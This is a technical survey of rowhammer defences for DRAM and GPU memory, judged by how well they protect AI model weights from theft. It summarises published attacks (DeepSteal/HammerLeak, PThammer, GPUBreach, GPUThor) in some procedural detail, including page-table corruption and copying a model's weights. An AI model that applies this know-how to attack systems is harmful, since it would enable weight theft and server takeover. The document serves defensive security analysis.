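An activation limit set slightly too high would leave only the weakest cells exposed. With 300 usable cells in the machine, coverage would be at most about 1%, which is too low for bit inference, but corrupting a page table might take only one of those cells.

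### Rows that stay open

A counter records how often a row opens but not how long it stays open. In a RowPress attack, the attacker keeps the row open longer each time, so each activation causes more disturbance and fewer are needed to flip a bit. Canpolat and colleagues take their lowest threshold for present-day chips, 1,000 activations, from the original RowPress study. Against such an attack, the limit of 4,320 in the example above would be more than four times too high.

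A manufacturer can allow for this by lowering the limit. That would add little slowdown, because Canpolat and colleagues measured about the same slowdown at a threshold of 1,000 as at 10,000. The controller can also close rows promptly, which is how *From Fleet to Lab* proposes to deal with RowPress.

RowPress may be weaker on real machines than in the laboratory. In *McSee*, Jattke, Marazzi and colleagues (2025) recorded the signals between processor and memory with an oscilloscope and found that rows stay open for much less time than RowPress research had assumed. How long a row stays open depends on how the controller schedules requests, so memory manufacturers can't count on that time being short. Semiconductor Engineering's *DRAM's Whac‑A‑Mole Security Crisis* describes RowPress as a growing threat and the new refresh commands as an imperfect defence against it.

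A lower limit would not help against ColumnDisturb, because PRAC refreshes only the neighbours of a frequently activated row, not the distant rows that ColumnDisturb reaches.

### What counting costs

PRAC slows memory mainly because it updates a counter every time a row closes. *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware* (2025) reports that closing a row takes 20 nanoseconds longer, but the shortest time between two activations rises by only 4 nanoseconds because the standard shortens other steps. *Loaded Dice* calculates that a request needing to close one row and open another takes 42% longer.

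In most simulations, the resulting slowdown of ordinary programs is between 7% and 10%. *DAPPER* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, reports the lowest average slowdown and the highest single value for present-day thresholds.

| Study | Rowhammer threshold | Average slowdown | Largest slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPPER* | 4,000 | 7% | 20% |
| Canpolat and colleagues | 1,000 to 10,000 | 9.9% | 13.1% |
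| Canpolat and colleagues | 128 | 10.1% | 13.3% |
| Canpolat and colleagues | 64 | 11.8% | 15.7% |
| Canpolat and colleagues | 20 | 84.7% | 94.0% |

The slowdown barely changes until the threshold falls below 100, when protective refreshes start to take up much of the chip's time. *From Fleet to Lab* reports an 8.4% slowdown for PRAC. Tripling the refresh rate caused the same slowdown on the machine in the Phoenix experiments, but PRAC would give much stronger protection. PRAC also raised the memory's energy use by 18.5% in Canpolat and colleagues' simulations.

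*CnC-PRAC* (2025) describes an earlier design, Chronus, that keeps the counters in a separate part of the chip. This avoids most of the slowdown, but every activation then opens a second row for the counter, which can increase energy use by more than 10%.

A service that runs a model might lose less performance than these averages, because the penalty applies when the memory switches rows, and a program that reads weights in order gets a lot of data from each row before moving on. This is an inference, since none of these studies reports figures for neural networks.

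An attacker could also set off alerts to slow the machine down. In the worst case that Canpolat and colleagues simulated, one program took up 94% of the memory's capacity this way. That would disrupt a service without revealing anything about the model's weights.

### What is in use in 2026

Ordinary computers don't seem to use even RFM, the older and simpler command. Jattke, Marazzi and colleagues found that none of the Intel and AMD processors they tested sent it, although a third of their DDR5 devices needed it for proper protection. The Intel processors opened extra rows themselves to refresh possible victims, a method that the *McSee* project page compares to pTRR.

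PRAC needs new hardware in both the memory chip and the memory controller, so an operator cannot add it with a firmware update. Panopticon, an earlier Microsoft design that Saroiu describes in *Six Years of Rowhammer*, would have needed changes only to the memory. Google, which helped develop PRAC, says that current DDR5 systems lack it and that it will come with future versions of DDR5 and LPDDR6, the next generation of low-power memory. *Loaded Dice*, from May 2026, still calls PRAC optional in DDR5 and predicts wider adoption with DDR6, where it may become mandatory.

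*From Fleet to Lab* notes that large cloud companies now move memory modules from retired servers into new ones, so today's DDR5 modules may also remain in use for more than a decade.

Microsoft instead put the defence in the processor. Its Azure Cobalt 200 chip contains Sigries, which divides each bank into sections and uses a small table to track the rows opened most often in each section. If a program opens more rows than the table can track, Sigries switches that section to random refreshes for several minutes. Ordinary programs hardly ever cause this, so they lose no speed.

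The weak point is the switch. A row may already have used up much of its safe number of activations when the random refreshes take over. Sigries limits this exposure to about one hour per year for each section, or one refresh window in 8,760. That sounds negligible, but an attacker can move from section to section. A window lasts 32 milliseconds, so each section is exposed about once every 280 seconds. With 32 banks of eight sections each, some section is exposed every

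280 seconds / 256 ≈ 1.1 seconds.

*From Fleet to Lab* also puts the time to the first failure at about one second, compared with 13 years for PARA alone. It found that the switch back to the table is unsafe too, a possibility Microsoft's engineers had ruled out. A failure here means a row exceeds its safe number of activations. Nobody has reported actual bit flips on a Cobalt 200. Microsoft has not published the settings, so the number of sections and the other parameters are estimates. The paper proposes a replacement, FiRM, that adjusts the rate of refreshes during the switch.

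### A leak through the pauses

When a row reaches PRAC's limit, every program that uses the same memory has to wait. A program that keeps timing its own reads can therefore detect when some row has reached the limit. In 2025, two research groups independently used these delays to pass information. Both worked in simulation because they had no PRAC hardware to test.

Woo and Saileshwar measured an average read time of 545 nanoseconds when an alert led to one RFM command, and 1,669 nanoseconds when it led to four. They first built covert channels, in which two cooperating programs exchange data they are not supposed to share. In the simpler channel, the sender signals a 1 by hammering a row until it causes an alert, and a 0 by doing nothing. This channel carried 11 to 41 kilobits per second, depending on the limit.

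A faster version needs both programs to have data in the same row. The sender opens the row some number of times, and the receiver then opens it until an alert comes. If the limit is 256 and the alert comes after the receiver has opened the row 49 times, the sender opened it 207 times. That count can encode several bits, so the rate rises to between 39 and 124 kilobits per second.

The same method works on a victim that does not cooperate. Woo and Saileshwar chose an old version of AES encryption that looks up table values at positions that depend on the secret key. The table occupied 16 rows shared with the attacker. The attacker kept one byte of the input constant and varied the rest, so the victim opened one row about twice as often as the others. After 200 encryptions, the attacker opened the 16 rows in turn, and the first to cause an alert was the one the victim had opened most. This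 revealed four of the eight bits in one byte of the key, and repeating it for every byte revealed 64 of the key's 128 bits.

Bostancı, Canpolat and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Covert and Side Channel Vulnerabilities Introduced by RowHammer Defenses*, built similar covert channels that carried 38.6 kilobits per second through PRAC and 48.6 through RFM. They also recorded the pattern of alerts while a browser loaded one of 11 websites. A program using only this pattern guessed the right site 80% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. The attacker shared no rows with the browser. But the experiment assumed a rowhammer threshold of 64, at which ordinary browsing causes many alerts. At a threshold of 1,024, Woo and Saileshwar saw almost no alerts from ordinary programs.

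### Closing the leak

Shortening the pause does not help much. Bostancı and colleagues found that it would have to be under 10 nanoseconds to be indistinguishable from normal delays, but refreshing the neighbours of one row takes at least 192 nanoseconds. Both groups therefore propose sending RFM commands on a fixed schedule, often enough that no row reaches the limit. The timing of the pauses then does not depend on what programs do.

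| Fix | Slowdown at a threshold of 1,024 | Slowdown at lower thresholds | Effect on the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule with counters (Woo and Saileshwar) | 3.4%, in addition to the cost of counting | 22.6% at 128 | closes it |
| Fixed schedule without counters (Bostancı and colleagues) | 7.0% in total | 94.5% at 64 | closes it |
| Counters that start at random values (Bostancı and colleagues) | 16.0% in total | 46.6% at 64 | reduces the channel's capacity by 86% |

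The overheads in the first two rows of the table are closer than they look, because Woo and Saileshwar compare their fix with a machine that already has PRAC's counters, while Bostancı and colleagues compare theirs with a machine that has no defence. If the counters add about 10% overhead, the total with the first fix is roughly 13%. At a threshold of 4,096, close to that of today's weakest chips, the first fix adds only 0.6% on top of the counters.

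Some defences avoid this problem. Bostancı and colleagues note that an attacker cannot reliably trigger PARA's random refreshes, and that TRR's extra refreshes are hidden within ordinary refresh operations.

### What the pauses could show about a model

The delay of an ECC repair shows whether a particular cell flipped, but a PRAC alert depends only on how often a row is activated. PRAC alerts revealed part of an AES key because the key determined which rows the program read.

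Weights normally don't affect how often rows are opened, because an ordinary neural network layer reads all of its weights for every query, whatever their values. Two models with the same architecture should therefore open the same rows equally often. This channel seems unlikely to reveal the weights of such a layer, though none of the work described here has tried it on a neural network. Software that saves time by skipping weights equal to zero might be an exception, since the rows it skips would show where the zeros are.

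The pauses might also reveal the sizes of a model's layers, which could affect how many rows a query opens and in what order. Rakin and colleagues assumed that their attacker already knew the architecture, so the pauses could supply some of the information that their attack requires. Some language models use only a few groups of their weights for each word, and an attacker might learn from the pauses which groups a query used.

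Leaked activation counts may put users at more risk than the model's owner. A language model starts by looking up each word of a prompt in a table. An entry of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 8 KB, the size of a whole memory row, so an attacker who could count how often each row opens might learn which words people were typing. But controllers often spread neighbouring data across banks, and the processor's caches answer many repeated lookups without opening a row, so the counts would be much less clear than in the AES experiment.

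Covert channels matter for weights in the narrower case where a malicious program can already read the weights but has no network connection. It could pass them to another program on the same machine. Sending the 11 million 8-bit weights of ResNet-18 would take 38 minutes at 38.8 kilobits per second, the rate Woo and Saileshwar give for a PRAC channel with a limit of 1,024. A 16 GB language model would take 38 days. An older method, which times how long the memory takes to switch rows, reaches 2.1 megabits per second according to Bostancı and colleagues and would need about 17 hours for the larger model. Closing every row immediately after use blocks the older method but not the PRAC channel.

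## Can placing the weights apart from other programs stop it?

Counting activations needs new hardware, but software can separate memory on machines that operators already own. Both ways of reading weights require the attacker's memory to be physically next to the weights or a page table. If enough unused rows, called guard rows, separate the attacker's memory from both, the attacker can still flip bits, but only in memory that holds nothing of value.

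Separation can stop both routes if the operator separates the right parties and knows the physical location of the memory rows. The best-known early design separates only the operating system's core from ordinary programs, so it does not prevent bit inference. Designs that separate every program or every customer do prevent it. A single large model may need only a few megabytes of guard rows.

### Whose memory has to be apart?

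| Design | What it keeps apart | Bit inference against another program's weights | Memory given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATT | the operating system's core and ordinary programs | still possible | a few rows per bank |
| CTA | page tables and everything else | still possible | a region for page tables |
| ZebRAM | every row that holds data | blocked if the guard rows stay empty | 50% to 80% |
| Siloz | virtual machines | blocked between virtual machines, possible inside one | up to 1.5%, plus whatever each virtual machine leaves unused |
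| Citadel | programs or groups of programs | blocked | 7.4% on average, nearer 25% on some servers |

*CAn't Touch This* (Brasser, Davi and colleagues, 2016) describes CATT, which splits each memory bank into one part for the kernel, the core of the operating system, and another for ordinary programs, with a few unused rows in between. No program then has a row next to a page table. But one user's weights can still lie beside another user's pages, which is enough for bit inference. Rakin and colleagues assumed that the operating system protected the kernel's data, because their attack never touches it.

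CATT also leaves attackers other ways to take control of the machine. Konoth, Oliverio and colleagues (2018), in *ZebRAM*, cite an attack that flipped bits in sudo, a program that grants administrator rights. The code for sudo lies outside the memory that CATT protects.

CTA protects page tables by putting them at the top of physical memory, in rows whose cells can flip only from 1 to 0. A flip can then only lower the address in an entry, so it can never make an entry for a user's page point to a page table. This design does not protect weights from bit inference either.

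### Making the processor do the hammering

CATT and CTA work only if attackers cannot open rows they have no permission to access. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2020) got around this in *PThammer*. When a program uses an address that the processor has not translated recently, the processor looks it up in the page tables. An attacker can force the same lookups repeatedly, which makes the processor open rows of page tables inside the protected region and flips bits in other page tables nearby.

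On three machines with DDR3 memory, the attack flipped a bit in a page table within 15 minutes and then took control of the system. CATT may make the attack easier, because it packs the page tables into a smaller area, so more of them are next to each other.

The evidence against the individual designs is less direct. Zhang and colleagues could not obtain the code for CATT or CTA, so they imitated CATT by crowding page tables together on ordinary Linux, and gained control within three bit flips. For CTA, they attacked the records of users' privileges on an unprotected kernel, which took seven flips. They only argued that the attack would defeat RIP-RH, which separates users from one another but leaves the kernel unprotected.

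The remedy is to put guard rows between page tables as well. This takes little memory, because page tables are small. A server with 128 GB of memory in 4 KB pages needs about 256 MB for the lowest level of its page tables. If each row of tables has two guard rows, the guard rows take up another 512 MB, or 0.4% of the memory.

A similar trick might work on weights. Every query makes the service read its own weights, which can open rows the attacker has no permission to access. Keeping the attacker's pages out of the weights' rows may therefore not be enough if the attacker still owns a neighbouring row. It is unknown whether queries could open the weights' rows often enough to flip bits.

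### Guard rows throughout memory

ZebRAM avoids having to decide who needs protection from whom. It stores ordinary data only in every second row and uses the rows in between as guards. With g guard rows for each row of data, the share of memory lost is

g / (g + 1).

Using one guard row for every row of data takes up 50% of the memory. The Half-Double attack flips bits two rows away, so at least two guard rows are needed, which take up 67%. Loughlin, Rosenblum and colleagues (2023) report in *Siloz* that modern server modules need four, which take up 80%.

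ZebRAM recovers some of this loss by using the guard rows as swap space, where the operating system puts pages it does not currently need. Software checks each page for errors when the system retrieves it. Konoth and colleagues attacked their own design in five six-hour runs, and ZebRAM detected all 20,396 bit flips and corrected all but six. Standard benchmark programs ran 4% to 5% slower, but the slowdown grows steeply when programs need more than half of the memory. *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation* (Saxena, Wang and Daglis, 2024) puts it at a factor of three when 70% is in use.

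Reusing the guard rows could also let an attacker infer bits of the weights again. The attacker's swapped-out page may land in a guard row next to the weights and serve as a sampling row. ZebRAM would repair any flip, but the repair takes time, and ECC memory leaks bits through the same kind of delay. Swapping is itself slow, which might hide the repair delay. Nobody appears to have tested this, and an operator can avoid the risk by leaving the guard rows empty.

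GuardION places a single guard row between the data of different parties, so Half-Double could reach across it. According to its project page, *rampage and guardion*, GuardION is a prototype that stops RAMPAGE, an attack that gives an app full control of a device, and no operating system uses the defence yet.

Another idea is to let other programs' data stay next to the weights but stop using the memory cells that are prone to flip. B-CATT blocks every page in which a test has found a flip. On the DeepSteal machine, this would have blocked 71% of all pages. Konoth and colleagues cite modules where the figure exceeds 95%. They also saw bits flip in different places in the same module at different times, so even blocking that many pages would miss some weak cells.

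### Separate sections of the chip for each virtual machine

Cloud providers usually give each customer a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but shares memory chips with other virtual machines. The software that runs them, called a hypervisor, controls which memory each one can access. This restriction does not stop rowhammer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compromised the hypervisor by flipping bits from inside a virtual machine, although they describe the attack, HyperHammer, as a proof of concept on a very particular configuration.

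Siloz changes the hypervisor so that it uses a boundary already present in the chip. Each bank consists of subarrays, blocks of 512 to 2,048 rows that are electrically separate from one another. According to Loughlin and colleagues, hammering in one subarray cannot flip bits in another. Siloz takes one subarray from every bank and gives the whole group to one virtual machine. On their test server, a group contained

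192 banks × 1,024 rows × 8 KB = 1.5 GB.

A virtual machine can use several groups, and the hypervisor has its own groups. Because each group includes every bank, programs can still read from many banks at once, and average speed stayed within 0.5% of an unmodified system's.

The hypervisor's page tables determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. An attacker who corrupted one could give a virtual machine access to memory outside its group. All of these tables fit into a single row in each bank, and Siloz surrounds that row with unused rows, which takes about 0.024% of each bank. This arrangement should also resist a version of PThammer, because one virtual machine's lookups open the same row that holds the other machines' tables, and opening a row recharges it.

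Siloz does not separate programs inside the same virtual machine. In both RAMBleed and DeepSteal, the attacker and the victim ran under one operating system, so Siloz would not have stopped either experiment. It protects a company that has a virtual machine to itself from other customers, but not from a malicious program that gets into the company's own virtual machine.

ColumnDisturb is a disturbance that travels along shared bitlines into neighbouring sections of a chip, which casts doubt on the assumption that subarrays are independent. If attackers learned to exploit it, a provider could leave an empty group between customers, which would take 1.5 GB of memory out of use per boundary on the test server.

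### Smaller regions for single programs

A group of 1.5 GB suits a virtual machine but wastes memory on a small program. Saxena and colleagues designed Citadel to isolate individual programs, which would cover the situation in DeepSteal. It replaces the part of Linux that allocates memory. Each program gets chunks of 16 rows across all banks, two of which are guard rows. If a program needs more memory, Citadel tries to give it the next chunk, which needs no guard rows because both chunks belong to the same program. Very small programs share rows, with guard rows on either side. This is safe from bit inference, because no program can read the guard rows and use them as sampling rows.

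Saxena and colleagues tested ten mixes of programs on a server with 128 GB of memory. Citadel increased memory use by 7.4% on average and 15.8% at worst, and its own operations took less than 1% of the running time. Most of the extra memory was reserved for programs but unused. The average increase in memory use was still only about 9% with four guard rows instead of two.

In the same tests, ZebRAM could run only four of the ten mixes and Siloz only five, because they ran out of usable memory. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Siloz, because Saxena and colleagues imitated it in their own software and gave every program a separate group, whereas its designers intended one or more groups for a whole virtual machine.

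Citadel's prototype does not yet place page tables in their own protected regions, and the tests only simulated the memory this would use. Until the prototype does this, an attacker could still try PThammer.

Kawasaki and Akiyama (2025) tested both designs in *A Simulation-based Evaluation Framework for Inter-VM RowHammer Mitigation Techniques*. They simulated an attack from one virtual machine on another under three ways of assigning addresses to rows. Without protection, bits flipped in the victim's memory every time. With Siloz, the flips stayed in the attacker's own subarrays, and with Citadel they fell in the guard rows. This confirms that the two designs place memory as intended, but it is weak evidence about real chips. The simulator treated subarrays as completely independent, so it could not have revealed a problem like ColumnDisturb.

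### What guard rows cost for one model

A language model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up about 14 GB. Suppose that an operator puts all of it in one continuous block of rows on a memory module with 32 banks, with two guard rows at each end. The guard rows take up

4 rows × 32 banks × 8 KB = 1 MB,

or 0.007% of the model's size. Leaving every second row unused would cost another 14 GB.

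Interleaving raises this figure because processors spread neighbouring addresses over all banks and channels (the separate connections to the memory modules), so a guard row has to extend across every bank. On the server in the Siloz experiments, each processor has 192 banks, so the same four guard rows take up 6 MB. The total stays small because the model also spreads across more banks and covers fewer rows in each.

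| Arrangement for a 14 GB model | Memory lost |
|---|---|
| One block, 32 banks, two guard rows at each end | 1 MB |
| One block, 192 banks, two guard rows at each end | 6 MB |
| One block, 192 banks, four guard rows at each end | 12 MB |
| Ten whole Siloz groups of 1.5 GB | 1 GB |
| 1,024 scattered Citadel chunks, 128 banks | 2 GB |
| One guard row for every row of weights | 14 GB |
| Four guard rows for every row of weights | 56 GB |

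Keeping the weights in one continuous block of memory matters more than the number of guard rows. The 14 GB of weights fill about 1.8 million rows. Even with no guard rows, only the two outermost rows in each of the 32 banks would border other programs' memory. These 64 rows hold about 0.004% of the weights, and the attacker could read only the bits beside usable cells. DeepSteal worked because the attacker could scatter the weights among its own pages. An operator can prevent this by reserving the whole block when the machine starts, before the free memory becomes fragmented. Saxena and colleagues cite a finding that memory on busy servers becomes fragmented within an hour.

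But guarding the weights alone does not stop page-table corruption, so the operator has to protect the page tables too.

### When the map is wrong

Software can keep rows apart only if it knows which addresses belong to which rows. This mapping is often secret, and it varies with the processor model and the arrangement of memory modules.

On the Skylake server in the Siloz experiments, the memory controller fills rows in blocks of 16, alternating between two separate ranges of addresses. If a model occupied one range and a stranger's program the other, the first and last rows of each of the model's blocks, which hold 12.5% of its weights, would border the stranger's memory. Siloz avoids this by working out how addresses actually map to rows and keeping both ranges in the same group.

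The memory module may rearrange rows again. Loughlin and colleagues describe several ways in which this happens:

- Manufacturers replace faulty rows with spare ones, sometimes in another part of the chip. One study found that this affected about 0.15% of rows in server modules.
- Some manufacturers scramble the order of rows within groups of eight.
- The DDR4 standard changes some bits of the row number on parts of each module, so one row number can refer to different physical positions.

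A spare row can be in a different subarray from the row it replaces, whatever the subarray's size. Siloz would then have to stop using the affected pages, although its designers found no sign of such replacements in their experiments. Scrambling and the DDR4 changes do not move a row out of its subarray if the subarray's size is a power of two, as on the Siloz test server. For other sizes, Siloz has to give up as much as 1.5% of the memory. Rearranging rows affects Citadel more because its chunks are smaller. On a server that rearranges rows in these ways, each chunk may have up to four neighbours, which makes chunks harder to join, and the overhead could approach 25%.

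A few misplaced rows hardly matter for bit inference. If 0.15% of the rows holding a 14 GB model had moved next to an attacker's memory, about 2,800 rows would be exposed, but DeepSteal gained little until it had recovered about half of the most significant bits. With page-table corruption, however, one exposed row of page tables may be enough for an attack. An operator who is unsure of the mapping should therefore protect the page tables first, for example by using the hardware checks that newer Intel and AMD servers offer for the hypervisor's tables. These checks detect a corrupted entry before the processor uses it.

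### Settings that make the weights hard to place

HammerLeak, the reading stage of DeepSteal, has to move the weights next to thousands of different cells. Operators who cannot install a new memory allocator can still block most of HammerLeak's steps with ordinary settings.

| Setting | What it takes away | What an attacker could try instead |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the weights in memory | moving them by forcing them out to disk | cause the service to restart and load them again |
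| Limit each user's memory | filling the machine to push the weights out | use several accounts |
| Run the model on its own processor cores | control over which freed page the model receives | free many pages and search for the weights |
| Give each user separate copies of libraries | precise timing of the model's layers | watch for delays in the shared processor cache |
| Turn off page deduplication | library pages shared without the operator's intention | the same cache delays |
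| Use a whole machine for one customer | the attacker's program | break into software that the customer runs |

Locking the weights in place gives the most protection for the least effort. In the DeepSteal experiment, each page of weights lay beside roughly 19 usable cells per round, enough to read 19 of the page's 32,768 bits. If the weights never move, the attacker can read only that share of them, about 0.06%. A restart gives the attacker another set of cells, but recovering half of the most significant bits took about 1,000 rounds, and an operator would notice that many restarts. If the service always reloads its weights into the same reserved block, a restart reveals nothing new.

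The cloud provider that worked with Loughlin and colleagues already does not share memory between customers, and its hypervisor cannot move a virtual machine's memory to disk. An attacker in another virtual machine would therefore fail at HammerLeak's first step. The operating system inside the customer's virtual machine may still swap memory to disk, so the customer has to lock the weights in memory there too.

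Running the model on a different core from the attacker's program removes the attacker's control over where the weights are placed in memory. Linux hands out the most recently freed page first, but it keeps a separate, short list of these pages for each core. In HammerLeak, the attacker frees chosen pages in a particular order on the same core as the model, and so knows which page of weights will land where. From another core, the attacker could free enough pages to overflow the list into the general pool, but would then lose track of the order. The attacker would have to work out which weights any leaked bits came from, which might be feasible if the model's weights closely resemble those of a public model.

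Shared libraries help HammerLeak decide when to free memory pages. The list of freed pages holds only about 512 pages, or 2 MB, so the 11 million weights of ResNet-18 need at least six batches. HammerLeak frees each batch just before the model reads the corresponding weights. To find that moment, it times its own access to library code that both programs share, which is faster when the model has just used that code. Without shared libraries, Rakin and colleagues suggest watching which parts of the processor's cache the model uses. An operator can counter this by dividing the cache between users.

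Turning off page deduplication, which merges identical pages from different programs to save space, is a limited defence. Other rowhammer attacks have used deduplication to place data, but Rakin and colleagues found that it did not work on the weights in PyTorch. In their attack, deduplication could only help the attacker share library pages with the model.

Most of these settings do little against page-table corruption, because that attack doesn't move the weights. A memory limit helps if it also counts page tables, since Zhang and colleagues filled about a quarter of their test machines' memory with them. They suggest an operator could detect their attack by looking for programs that create so many page tables.

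Giving one customer the whole machine protects the weights from other customers on both routes. For a large model the extra cost may be small, because the model needs most of the machine anyway. The remaining danger is code that the operator lets in, such as a compromised library or programs written by the users of a service. An operator who runs users' programs should run them on a different machine from the one that holds the weights.

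## What protects weights held in GPU memory?

An operator can lock weights in main memory or surround them with guard rows because Linux or a hypervisor decides where data goes. On a graphics processor (GPU), Nvidia's driver decides this and offers few comparable settings. Large models usually run on GPUs, so their weights depend mostly on the card's own defences for protection.

Defences against rowhammer are weak on Nvidia workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. With error correction off, which is the default, an ordinary program can take control of such a card's memory in about a minute and could then copy any weights stored there. Researchers also took control of one type of card with error correction on, after four days of preparation. No published attack has flipped bits on a server card with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind companies usually use to run their largest models, but there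 have been few tests.

### How GPU memory differs from main memory

GDDR6 is a type of DRAM that manufacturers solder onto the card around the processor, while HBM chips are stacked beside the processor. With either type, an operator who finds vulnerable memory has to replace the whole card. Researchers also can't easily insert the instruments they used to study error correction and refresh on servers, so they have to infer most of what the card does from timing.

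The controller refreshes every GDDR6 row within 32 milliseconds, as in DDR5, but the rows are smaller. *GPUThor* reports 384 banks of about 65,000 rows each for the RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory. This implies that each row holds 2 KB, a quarter of a typical row in main memory.

Nvidia does not publish which addresses belong to which rows. Timing reveals which addresses share a bank, as it does on ordinary computers, but the order of the rows is harder to find. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues located the two rows physically next to each of several weak cells and found that their row numbers differed from the cell's by 1 to 7. If Nvidia placed guard rows by row number alone, some would be in the wrong place.

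GDDR6 chips also have target row refresh (TRR). Earlier work found that it tracks 16 rows per bank. *GPUThor* estimates that TRR makes its protective refreshes only once in about 72 refresh intervals, or every 137 microseconds. A program can open rows in one bank about 1,700 times in that time.

GPUs also had an accidental defence because they merge repeated requests for the same row to save time. A program that asks for a row several times may therefore open it only once, which made early attempts at hammering much weaker than they appeared.

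### From eight flips to millions

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used an attack called GPUHammer to cause eight bit flips on an A6000 GPU, with 30 hours of hammering per bank. They found no flips on an A100, which is a server card with HBM, or on a laptop's RTX 3080. They used a single flip to reduce an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, but this attack changed weights without revealing them.

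In April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported three attacks that went further: GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach. Hu and colleagues knew the row order, so they could hammer a cell from both sides, and they counted an average of 129 bit flips per bank. They tested 25 cards from two generations and found nearly all of the A6000s vulnerable, so the original result was not due to one bad card. Tom's Hardware reports that GeForge caused 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a gaming card, and 202 on an A6000. GPUBreach caused 34 flips across six banks.

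GPUThor, published in August 2026, raised these numbers to the level of attacks on main memory. It stopped the GPU from merging requests and, as Blacksmith had done on DDR4, opened the aggressor row more often than the decoy rows that distract TRR. An aggressor row could then receive up to 110,000 activations per refresh window, while the weakest cells flipped after 12,300.

The developers tested four banks on each of four cards, with error correction off, and compared their method with GPUHammer's:

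| Card | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per GB | Time to take control with GPUHammer | Time to take control with GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

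These densities equal 8 to 44 flips per million cells, compared with a median of 33 for DDR4 modules under Blacksmith. If the other banks of the A6000 resemble the four tested, the card has about 5.5 million weak cells.

The number of bit flips found on the A6000 rose 2,600-fold solely because the hammering method changed. The low counts of 2025 were therefore weak evidence of how well GDDR6 cells resist rowhammer, and cards on which nobody has yet found a flip may still be vulnerable.

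### Reading and copying everything on the card

The driver keeps each program's page tables in the card's own memory, in blocks of 2 MB. It places the first block far from ordinary data, but when that block is full, it places the next one among ordinary data, where an attacker can hammer the adjacent rows. With the usual 2 MB pages, a program would have to allocate about 256 GB of data to fill the first block, far more than the card has. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues reduced this to 1 GB by making the driver use smaller pages.

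They then flipped a bit in a page-table entry so that it pointed to another page table, which they could rewrite at will. Nine of their 34 flips were in suitable positions. Finding a suitable flip took about three hours, and the attack then took 17 seconds on average.

GPUBreach is the only one of these attacks whose developers are known to have copied a model's weights. They copied a 16 GB model in a minute and a half, or roughly 180 MB per second. In another experiment, they read 2 MB blocks in 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds, which is 7 to 20 GB per second. At that speed, the same weights would take one to three seconds to read, and sending them over a network would probably take longer.

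A thief also has to work out where each layer of the model begins. Lin and colleagues calculated the average, spread and share of zeros for each layer and compared them with those of public models, which took about 15 minutes. Fine-tuned models scored at least 0.97 against their own family, where 1 is a perfect match. Some families were hard to tell apart. For example, Mistral models also scored 0.94 against Llama 2. A thief who identifies the family also knows the architecture and the usual order of the layers. Rebuilding a fine-tuned model from the copy should then mostly require sorting the data, although Lin and colleagues did not try it.

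### What an IOMMU protects

An attacker who controls a GPU's page tables can also point them to the computer's main memory. An IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a device can access, is supposed to prevent this. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the default firmware settings leave the IOMMU off.

| Attack, with error correction off | All of the card's memory | Main memory with the IOMMU off | Main memory with the IOMMU on |
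|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | no | no | no |
| GDDRHammer | yes | yes | no |
| GeForge | yes | yes | no |
| GPUBreach | yes | yes | yes, through flaws in Nvidia's driver |

The attack in *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, reached main memory only on machines without an active IOMMU. Disabling the IOMMU makes the attack easier, so Tom's Hardware has it backwards when it writes that GeForge works "even when IOMMU is disabled".

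GPUBreach got past an active IOMMU by using the small part of main memory that the card is allowed to write to. The driver read messages from the card there without checking the length stated in each one. A false length made the driver overwrite its own data, which the attacker used to gain root access (full administrator rights) on the computer. Lin and colleagues confirmed the flaw in driver versions 545 to 580. They assumed that the attacker had already learned certain operating system memory addresses by other means. Unlike a weak memory cell, this is a software flaw, which Nvidia can fix by making the driver check the messages.

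An IOMMU does not protect weights on the card, because an attacker can read those without accessing main memory. It does protect other copies of the model that an attacker with root access could read, such as the file the service loads from disk, or layers kept in main memory because they don't fit on the card.

### Why reducing the number of flips is not enough

A defence can prevent most flips and still fail, because page-table corruption needs only one suitable flip. If a new defence prevented 99% of GPUThor's flips on an A6000, about 55,000 weak cells would remain. If a quarter of these were in suitable positions, as in GPUBreach, an attacker could choose from almost 14,000.

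It would be more effective to keep the page tables out of the attacker's reach. Lin and colleagues suggest that the driver could always store them apart from ordinary data. This should take little memory. A program that uses all 48 GB of an A6000 in 2 MB pages needs 24,576 entries of 16 bytes each, or

24,576 × 16 bytes = 384 KB.

Even with 4 KB pages, the smallest size, the entries would take up about 100 MB, or 0.2% of the card's memory. Attackers might still make the GPU hammer the tables by forcing it to look up addresses, as PThammer did on ordinary processors. Lin and colleagues consider this harder on a GPU because its memory responds more slowly. They also recommend cryptographic checksums, which could let the hardware detect a changed entry before using it.

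Only Nvidia can make these changes. An operator can defend against GPUBreach by turning off unified memory, which moves data automatically between the card and main memory, because the attack depends on it for small pages. But some software needs unified memory, and turning it off may not stop GDDRHammer, because Hu and colleagues assumed the standard 2 MB pages in that attack.

### Could an attacker infer weights bit by bit?

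No published experiment has used bit inference on a GPU, but GPUThor's much higher counts justify recalculating the coverage ceiling. The next table assumes that every weak cell is usable and that the tested banks are typical of the whole card.

| Card | Estimated weak cells | Ceiling with 4 KB pages | Ceiling with 2 MB pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 5.5 million | almost 100% | 28% |
| RTX A5000 | 9.1 million | almost 100% | 42% |
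| RTX A4500 | 1.5 million | almost 100% | 9% |
| RTX A4000 | 1.2 million | almost 100% | 7% |

Nvidia's driver normally uses 2 MB pages for a model's weights, so the lower ceilings apply. These are all below 50%, a share that gave the attacker in DeepSteal little benefit.

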